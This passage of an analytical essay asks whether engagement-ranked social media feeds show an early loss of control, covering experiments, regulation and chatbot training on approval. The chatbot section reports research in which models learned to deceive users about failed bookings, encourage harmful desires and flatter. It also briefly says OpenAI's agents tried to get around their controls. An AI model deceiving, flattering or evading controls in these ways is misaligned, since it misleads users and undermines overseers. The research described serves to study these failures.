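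This is good evidence against blaming social media for the whole rise, but it is weak evidence about the feeds of the past decade. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. Social media may also affect people who never go online, if politicians and television presenters become more aggressive because aggression does well on these platforms.

In the dozen countries that Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied up to 2020, affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, although social media spread in all of them. Social media is therefore not enough by itself to polarise a country. It might still increase polarisation where other conditions are present, such as a contest between two parties and a partisan television industry. Twelve countries are too few to test that properly, because they differ in so many other ways.

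### Leaving social media

In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed there. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but much of this fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Their feelings towards the parties did not change significantly.

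A larger experiment, part of the Meta project, paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Leaving had close to zero effect on affective polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform has political effects, while switching off its ranking does not, because people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they have followed. This explanation fits the possible effect of leaving on support for Trump, but the effects on affective polarisation are too weak to support it.

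### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | 2 to 2.5 degrees, in the expected directions |
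| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative feeds | 6 months | Gap smaller by 1.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |

The effects appeared when researchers chose posts for their tone or quality. Switching to a chronological feed removes some divisive posts and adds others, while reducing posts from like-minded sources removes mostly harmless ones. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, people saw about one fewer uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each person's feed, although half of the participants had 22 or fewer moved. The two studies define "uncivil" and "hostile" differently, but the difference in the number of posts is large enough to explain why only one experiment found an effect.

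Whether "the algorithm" polarises people depends on what it is compared with. The evidence suggests that ranked feeds are slightly more polarising than feeds that reduce hostile posts, and about as polarising as chronological ones.

A feed can change people's opinions without polarising them, which also matters for interpreting Gauthier and colleagues' results. Suppose left-wing voters average 20 on a scale of conservative opinion and right-wing voters average 80. If a feed moves everyone 5 points to the right, the averages become 25 and 85, still 60 points apart. If it moves only the right-wing voters 5 points, the gap grows to 65.

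X's ranking may have pushed the two sides further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more. The change in views came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. For anyone worried about control, a shift in opinion might matter more than polarisation, because a platform whose ranking moves users' politics in one direction has some power over elections, whether or not its owner intends it.

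### One user's feed and a whole society

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. That is a good way to measure how a feed affects the person reading it, but it misses effects that reach everybody.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranked feeds directly widen the gap between each user's ratings of the two parties by 1 point. The feeds also reward politicians for insulting their opponents, and the insults spread through speeches and television and widen everybody's gap by another 4 points. If researchers switch off ranking for some users, those users' gap will shrink by 1 point compared with the control group's. Both groups will still hear the insults, so the experiment will miss four-fifths of the total effect.

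Feeds could also affect a whole society by misleading people about what the public believes. In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that platforms do this by amplifying a small number of extreme voices. A voter who thinks most of her opponents are extremists may come to fear them, even if her own views stay moderate. Stray and colleagues tested one version of this idea by asking people how much support they thought there was for partisan violence. The alternative feeds did not significantly change their answers, but those feeds reached too few people to change what politicians or influencers posted.

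Stray and colleagues expect that a platform would reduce polarisation more by changing everyone's feed than by changing only some users' feeds, because less polarised people share less polarising material and people who post for a living would have a reason to be more constructive. This is plausible, but the change might do less than they expect, because users who enjoy conflict could move to a rival, as Parler's users did when it went offline.

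Nobody knows how large these wider effects are. The experiments neither prove that feeds have transformed politics nor rule out the main way in which feeds might do harm.

### What the experiments have not tested

All the main experiments took place in the United States, and most ran during a presidential election campaign, when people may be unusually hard to influence. None altered TikTok's feed, which depends more on recommendations than other platforms' feeds do. The longest experiment lasted six months, but many people have used feeds for more than a decade.

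The participants had also used social media before the experiments began. If a feed has most of its effect in the first year, as people decide whom to follow, these experiments came too late to measure it. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but the people who switched to the ranked feed were already active users of X. Nyhan and colleagues found no differences according to how long people had been on Facebook, which is mild evidence against a large early effect.

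Researchers have also avoided making feeds more hostile for long periods. Piccardi and colleagues increased hostile content for only a week. Nyhan and colleagues chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content instead of increasing it, though they acknowledge that an increase might have a larger effect. Evidence about the effects of prolonged exposure to hostile posts will therefore probably have to come from changes that platforms make for their own reasons.

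A platform could measure the wider effects by introducing a new ranking system in randomly chosen regions a year or two before the others. Researchers would survey people in every region, including those who don't use the platform, and record how local politicians and newspapers behave. If people who never open the feed became less hostile in the regions with the new system, the effect would have to have reached them through other people. The study would need many regions, because local events such as a strike or a close election could easily hide a change of one or two degrees.

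## Whether anyone can still change or stop the feeds

If social media feeds were an early loss of control, attempts to correct them should be failing. Correcting a feed requires engineers who can change what it does, a company willing to let them even if rivals might gain, and some way for the public to compel a company that refuses. A feed that is easy to change can still go uncorrected for years if nobody with the power to change it wants to.

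### What Facebook's engineers could change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions" and show fewer articles and videos that people looked at passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The new ranking gave comments and reshares far more weight than likes.

In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the consequences of the change, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Facebook's managers had worried that people were commenting and posting less, and hoped the change would reverse this. Misinformation spread through reshares, and European political parties complained that they now had to attack their opponents to reach an audience. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen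 from 50% to 80% of its output.

Facebook staff proposed several remedies, including no longer favouring posts that the software predicted would set off long chains of comments and reshares. Facebook made this change for political and health content in the spring of 2020, and reduced the weight of reshares the same year. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, which had once counted as five likes, to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content.

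Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 US election are even better evidence of technical control. One of them gave more weight to Facebook's own scores for the quality of news publishers. That November, Kevin Roose and colleagues at the New York Times reported that mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR had become more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Facebook withdrew many of the measures after the election, then turned some back on when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

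Facebook could therefore change its feed within days, and nothing in the software prevented this. Its engineers were much worse at predicting the results, but engineers who can reverse a mistake before it does permanent damage still have control in the most basic sense.

### What Facebook was willing to change

Zuckerberg was more cautious about extending the change from political and health posts to the rest of the feed. According to an internal summary that Hagey and Horwitz quote, he did not want to do so if it would substantially reduce the interactions the 2018 change was meant to increase. Those interactions were originally used as a proxy for healthy conversation, but by 2020 keeping them high had become a reason to reject a change meant to make conversation healthier.

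Roose and colleagues describe a similar decision. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to recognise such posts and move them down the feed. It worked, but people opened Facebook slightly less often, so the company adopted a version that moved the posts down less.

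Companies may also overestimate how much such changes would reduce use. Merrill and Oremus report that removing the weight of the "angry" reaction did not affect how active users were, and Stray and colleagues also found in their six-month experiment that friendlier ranking need not reduce use. A company that rejects such a change because it wrongly expects to lose users has made a business mistake, but it hasn't lost control of its software.

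Competition could explain why companies refuse remedies that really are expensive. Suppose two platforms are deciding whether to limit how long teenagers can scroll. The invented scores in the table combine each company's income with the value its managers place on teenagers' welfare.

| | Rival limits scrolling | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company limits scrolling | 105 | 90 |
| Company does not | 110 | 100 |

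The company scores higher by refusing to limit scrolling, whether its rival sets a limit (110 against 105) or not (100 against 90). Both companies therefore refuse and score 100, although each would score 105 if both set limits. A fine of 15 for having no limit would reduce the scores for refusing to 95 and 85, so each company would then score higher by setting a limit.

The example also suggests a way to tell managers who are trapped by competition from those who prefer the money. Trapped managers should welcome a rule that binds every company, while the others should oppose it. Meta provided some evidence in August 2026, when it settled a lawsuit by US states over harm to children. Its chief legal officer said success depended on all other platforms following Meta's lead, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If YouTube, TikTok and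 Snap accept similar terms, Meta must place stricter limits on teenagers and pay the states more.

This fits the view that competition discourages restraint. But Meta called for a common rule only after the trial had begun, and a company that has just accepted expensive restrictions has an obvious interest in its rivals accepting them too. The case is therefore stronger evidence that competition matters than that Meta's managers had wanted the restrictions all along.

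### What users can change for themselves

Platforms have recently given users more direct control over their feeds. In December 2025 Instagram introduced a tool called "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics a user is predicted to like in short videos and lets the user ask for more or less of each. Threads, another Meta platform, followed in early 2026 with "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they post a request in ordinary words. Musk promised in 2025 that X's users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok.

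These tools address one weakness of engagement ranking by letting people state wishes that their clicks would not reveal. Someone who always stops to look at car crashes can ask not to see them. But the company still decides how much a request counts when it conflicts with the user's behaviour. The European Commission has provisionally concluded that TikTok gives such requests too little weight. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission thinks that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the software gives watch time priority over the user's request.

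Defaults also limit what such tools can achieve. Users have to know that a setting exists, find it and keep using it, and the people most absorbed in a feed may be the least likely to do so. Those who do can change only their own feeds, not what politicians post to attract everybody else's attention. Turning off the ranking also doesn't necessarily undo its effects, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

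### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable measures against them. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken it. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which rewards people with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design or face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in as much as 186 billion dollars in 2025, so the fine could be about 11 billion.

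After a July finding on the protection of minors, the European Commission reached another preliminary finding on 6 November, about how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough about it. For example, adding more varied videos did not make the harmful ones much less frequent, according to ČT24.

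ČT24 reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to the preferences users express and to stop using watch time as a criterion for recommendations. This proposed remedy goes further than a limit on scrolling because it would change the proxy objective itself. Most earlier rules instead dealt with particular kinds of content or with features such as notifications.

TikTok rejects the findings on its design and its ranking. It called the February finding "categorically false", and told Reuters that the November finding contained fundamentally inaccurate statements and that users already have direct control over what they see, as reported in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply before a final decision, which it could challenge in court.

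The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and, nearly three years later, has not issued a binding order to change the feed. That is slow, given that TikTok can change its ranking in days, but the investigation has produced some results. ČT24 reports that the part concerning advertising ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

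### American juries and settlements

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed them for harming her. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands of similar ones to reach trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

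The companies have since avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles. One plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before a trial planned for August, then dropped her remaining claims against Meta. Two other teenagers settled with TikTok and YouTube before their trial, and with Meta by the end of October. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). These settlements compensate individuals but don't establish which designs are unlawful.

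Juries elsewhere have imposed larger penalties. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that Meta faces a combined penalty of 942 million dollars in New Mexico for harm to children. In October, a judge there ordered Meta to pay another 25 billion dollars, but that case was about misleading statements on privacy and hate speech, so it is not evidence about control of the feed.

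The settlement with the states has done more to change the products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

| | Meta's obligation | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit unless a parent lifts it | One hour |
| Night-time use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts it | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
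| Likes | Numbers hidden | No change |
| Ranking | Option of a feed that is not personalised | No change |

An independent auditor will also have broad access to information and can report concerns to the states. A federal judge approved the agreement on the day the states announced it, and Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

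The states' agreement with Meta is strong evidence that governments can compel one of the largest platforms to act. The states sued in 2023 and obtained an enforceable agreement within three years, even though Meta denied their claims. The agreement covers almost the whole country.

The agreement has a much weaker effect on ranking. Adults' feeds stay the same, and teenagers get a personalised feed unless they choose otherwise. Katharina Kopp, deputy director of the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta makes its money by holding young people's attention, so the settlement leaves the cause of the problem in place. The payments may not change that incentive much, since $17 billion over ten years is $1.7 billion a year, and Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. The time limits could matter more,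 because they reduce how much teenage attention Meta can sell.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), an article in the church magazine *Insights* that draws on figures from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

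The effect on children was much smaller than that number suggests. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and its first results cover the first three months of the ban. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the proportion of children with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 42%. But overall use, which includes children without accounts of their own, fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

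A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Depending on the platform, roughly 15–19% of adolescents had used a fake account, and 9–29% had used somebody else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

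Weak enforcement explains part of this. About half of the children who kept their accounts told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to prove their age. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, so the three-month results may understate the ban's eventual effect. The ban may also work better on children who are now too young to have accounts, since they would have no habit to give up.

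The ban has had some unwelcome effects too. Insights reports that the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Opponents have also challenged the ban in Australia's High Court, arguing that it violates a right to political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

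Children got around the ban by finding other accounts because their friends were still online, and companies often failed to check ages. The ranking software did nothing to keep its young users, which matters for the question of control. The ban also left the ranking unchanged for everyone who remained, so its disappointing results don't show that governments are unable to change how feeds work.

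### Is an unused switch a form of control?

On one reading of this history, people have kept control of feeds and mostly chosen not to use it. Facebook's engineers found the problem with reshares and reduced it by changing a number. Managers rejected stronger remedies because they cared more about engagement, and legislators took years to give regulators the power to overrule them. This is a failure of governance, like a government's failure to stop a factory polluting a river. This reading fits the objection that a feed can be perfectly aligned with its owner while harming its users.

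On the other reading, the ability to turn off a feed provides little protection if nobody will use it. If every company expects to lose users by acting alone, and politicians, publishers and teenagers all depend on the platforms, a harmful system can keep running even though some people have the power to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this reading some support, because its definition of loss of control includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, not only those where it would be impossible.

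Profit is an easier obstacle to remove than dependence, because a large enough fine can make a harmful design unprofitable, as in the example of the two platforms. Shutting down a system that people depend on harms the people it is supposed to serve. A government that closed a platform would cut small businesses off from customers and friends off from one another. Changing how the platform ranks posts would do much less damage, and most critics ask only for that.

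The events of 2026 favour the governance reading. Courts and regulators have started to compel changes that the companies would not make on their own, and no company has said it cannot comply. But the other reading is still right about the delay. Eight years after Facebook's 2018 change, large platforms still rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, and governments have had more success changing the features around the ranking than the ranking itself.

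The Commission's case against TikTok could test whether feeds are too profitable or too embedded to correct. If TikTok stops ranking by watch time in Europe and stays in business there, that claim will be hard to defend. If it pays repeated fines and keeps the same ranking, or if European governments back down because voters object, the claim will look much stronger.

The two readings lead to different expectations about more powerful AI. If feeds are a governance failure, developers of stronger systems will often know about a fault and have a remedy before they are willing to use it. Liability, independent audits and rules that bind all competitors should shorten the delay. This reading gives no reason to expect the remedies to stop working, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep working, because feeds have never tried to get around their controls, whereas OpenAI's agents did in July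 2026.

If dependence is the real problem, a working off switch will matter less the longer people rely on a system. A hospital that has replaced its schedulers with AI could not switch the AI off overnight, even after finding that it treated some patients unfairly, because nobody would be left who could do the work. Correction would become slower and less complete as AI took over more essential tasks, even if the AI never resisted. Governments would therefore have to set conditions before a system becomes essential, for example by requiring hospitals to keep enough trained staff to manage without it.

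## Whether the same failure carries over to chatbots and AI agents

Social media feeds fail their users when they optimise for reactions that are a poor guide to what is good for those users. Chatbots can fail in the same way, because companies train them partly on how people react to their answers. Simulations and one well-documented accident suggest that this training can produce flattery, and in simulations it also produced deception. The comparison fits AI agents less well, because a developer can reward an agent for completing a task rather than for pleasing someone.

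### How training on approval works

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that some recommender systems also use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a feed.

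Paid raters usually judge which answers people prefer. Developers often train a second model to predict these judgements, so that it can score answers that no person has read. Users can also judge answers, at no cost to the company, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. In this example, with invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and would get a thumbs up from half of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and would get one from 90%. If the developer adds the approval rate to the quality score with a weight of 0.4, the candid answer scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.96. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10.

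A thumbs up may not be a better signal than a click, even though it is a deliberate judgement. The man rates the answer long before he finds out how the restaurant does, and he may enjoy encouragement more than good advice.

### What a model learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model learns when it is rewarded only for approval. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

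| Type of conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

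The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice conversations come closest to Russell's strong claim about feeds, because the model earned better ratings by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues accept that this part of the simulation was unrealistic.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users.

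The safeguards were only partly effective. The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, in some cases making up three-quarters of it. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it led to a subtler problem. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered people away from making them.

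No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers decided in advance how the susceptible users would react. It therefore shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but not how many people give such feedback. Larger models also learned harmful behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas the simulated feeds gained most from changing people over longer periods. A chatbot can earn approval immediately because it can write exactly what one person wants to hear, while a feed has to find a suitable post. Even a chatbot trained only for immediate approval can therefore learn to deceive people.

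### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

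OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the update seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. A social media platform can make the same mistake when it compares two feeds and keeps the more popular one.

The correction was much faster than most corrections to feeds. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. Facebook took about two years to reduce the weight it had given to reshares. OpenAI also promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

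OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people rated advice after seeing how it turned out. But it could also bring back the incentive, seen in the simulated feeds, to change users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky.

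### Flattery and dependence in 2026

Flattery extends beyond one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

An earlier version of the paper (Cheng et al., 2025) describes a test that used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had decided against the poster, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit users may be harsh judges, but harshness would explain the whole result only if they had wrongly blamed the poster in about half of these cases.

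In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one modified not to flatter. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people later apologised or came to depend on the model.

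Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of dependence and distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Software flagged conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

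That could still be a lot of people. At a rate of one in 2,000, a chatbot with 800 million conversations a week would have 400,000 such conversations in that time. Some of the most dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Others sent romantic messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of undermining a person's judgement received a thumbs up more often than average. Milli and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in Twitter's political posts, but the chatbot users expressed approval of what might harm them. Some of these users may sincerely want to leave decisions to a machine, so their approval isn't always a mistake.

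Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were giving ratings. The researchers saw each conversation separately and mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't follow what people did next. Other chatbots may have very different rates.

### Advertising in chatbots

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expected advertising to bring social media's problems to chatbots. In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024), they warned that people would struggle to tell whether a chatbot mentioned a product because it was a good answer or because the manufacturer had paid. They also expected assistants that know a person well to be as hard to leave as a social network.

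In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. If it does, it will avoid disguising paid recommendations as advice. But separate advertisements still give a company a reason to prolong conversations, because longer conversations have room for more of them. A flat subscription creates less of this pressure, since the customer pays the same however long she talks and the company has to pay for the computing power behind every answer. The company still has a reason to please her, because she might cancel.

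### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike flattery, which confirms what people already think, persuasion changes their views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured how well chatbots persuade. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to win them over to a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

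Talking to the AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. The researchers also compared ways to make the conversations more persuasive:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Different developer training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Picking the draft reply predicted to persuade best, with open models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
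| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 points |

Personalisation had only a small effect, which is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by finding each person's weak points. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and these were often less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

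Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced the accuracy of the open models' claims by about two percentage points, a small example of how optimising for a proxy objective can worsen something the objective leaves out. The same method made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could use the method too.

### AI against expert persuaders

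The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford then tested chatbots against people skilled at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published as a preprint in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

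| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had weeks to prepare, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them.

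Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

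AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might make the effect last longer, but the study did not test this.

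The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the conversations about politics typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long debating policy with an unknown account. The experiments also did not include face-to-face conversations or conversations with people the participants already trusted, such as friends or doctors.

Both research groups told the AI to persuade people, so the results show what chatbots can do on request, not what they would do unprompted. Giving people relevant facts isn't manipulation, but giving them more claims than they have time to check is closer to it, because it takes advantage of their limited attention. For loss of control, the most worrying use of this ability would be a misaligned system persuading the people who check its work. That would also require the system to pursue its own objective, which these experiments didn't measure.

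### Coordinated AI personas

AI can also affect people through the feed by running accounts that pose as people. Schneier and Sanders predicted in 2024 that AI would create thousands or even millions of fake personas to make an opinion seem more common than it is. Engagement ranking could make this more effective, because likes and replies from fake accounts would help a post rise in the feed unless the platform detected them. The personas would also add to the distorted picture of public opinion that Van Bavel describes.

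Researchers have observed more modest uses of AI. In 2023 a team at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that by 2026 AI was writing a growing share of social media posts. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

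This shows that the tools are in use, but not that networks of personas have changed an election or a population's opinions. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, coordination between agents is no longer the obvious obstacle. An operator still has to get accounts past a platform's checks and find people willing to listen. The Russian accounts of 2016 reached a large audience but had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes, though those accounts could not hold thousands of fluent conversations at once.

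Personas are also mainly a misuse problem, so they resemble a government's fake accounts more than a feed that nobody intended to be harmful.

### Manipulation as a risk of its own

Some AI companies and regulators now assess manipulation separately from other dangers. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

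The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code agree to assess their most advanced models for these risks and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially when people can't easily detect the influence.

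OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangers it tracks under its own framework. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models for political campaigning.

DeepMind's threshold concerns people who misuse a model, so it is a poor fit for the kind of failure seen in feeds. GPT-4o flattered its users without anyone misusing it, and the harm to any one person may have been far from severe. OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's everyday behaviour addresses this kind of failure more directly. A threshold based on changes in belief would also depend heavily on when researchers measured those changes, since most of the effect on opinions faded within months.

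### Better tools and the same incentive

Engineers can correct a chatbot in ways that would not work on a ranking model. They can tell it in words not to flatter people, test it in thousands of conversations before release, and reward candid answers in training. Cheng and colleagues modified a chatbot so that it no longer endorsed most of what users did.

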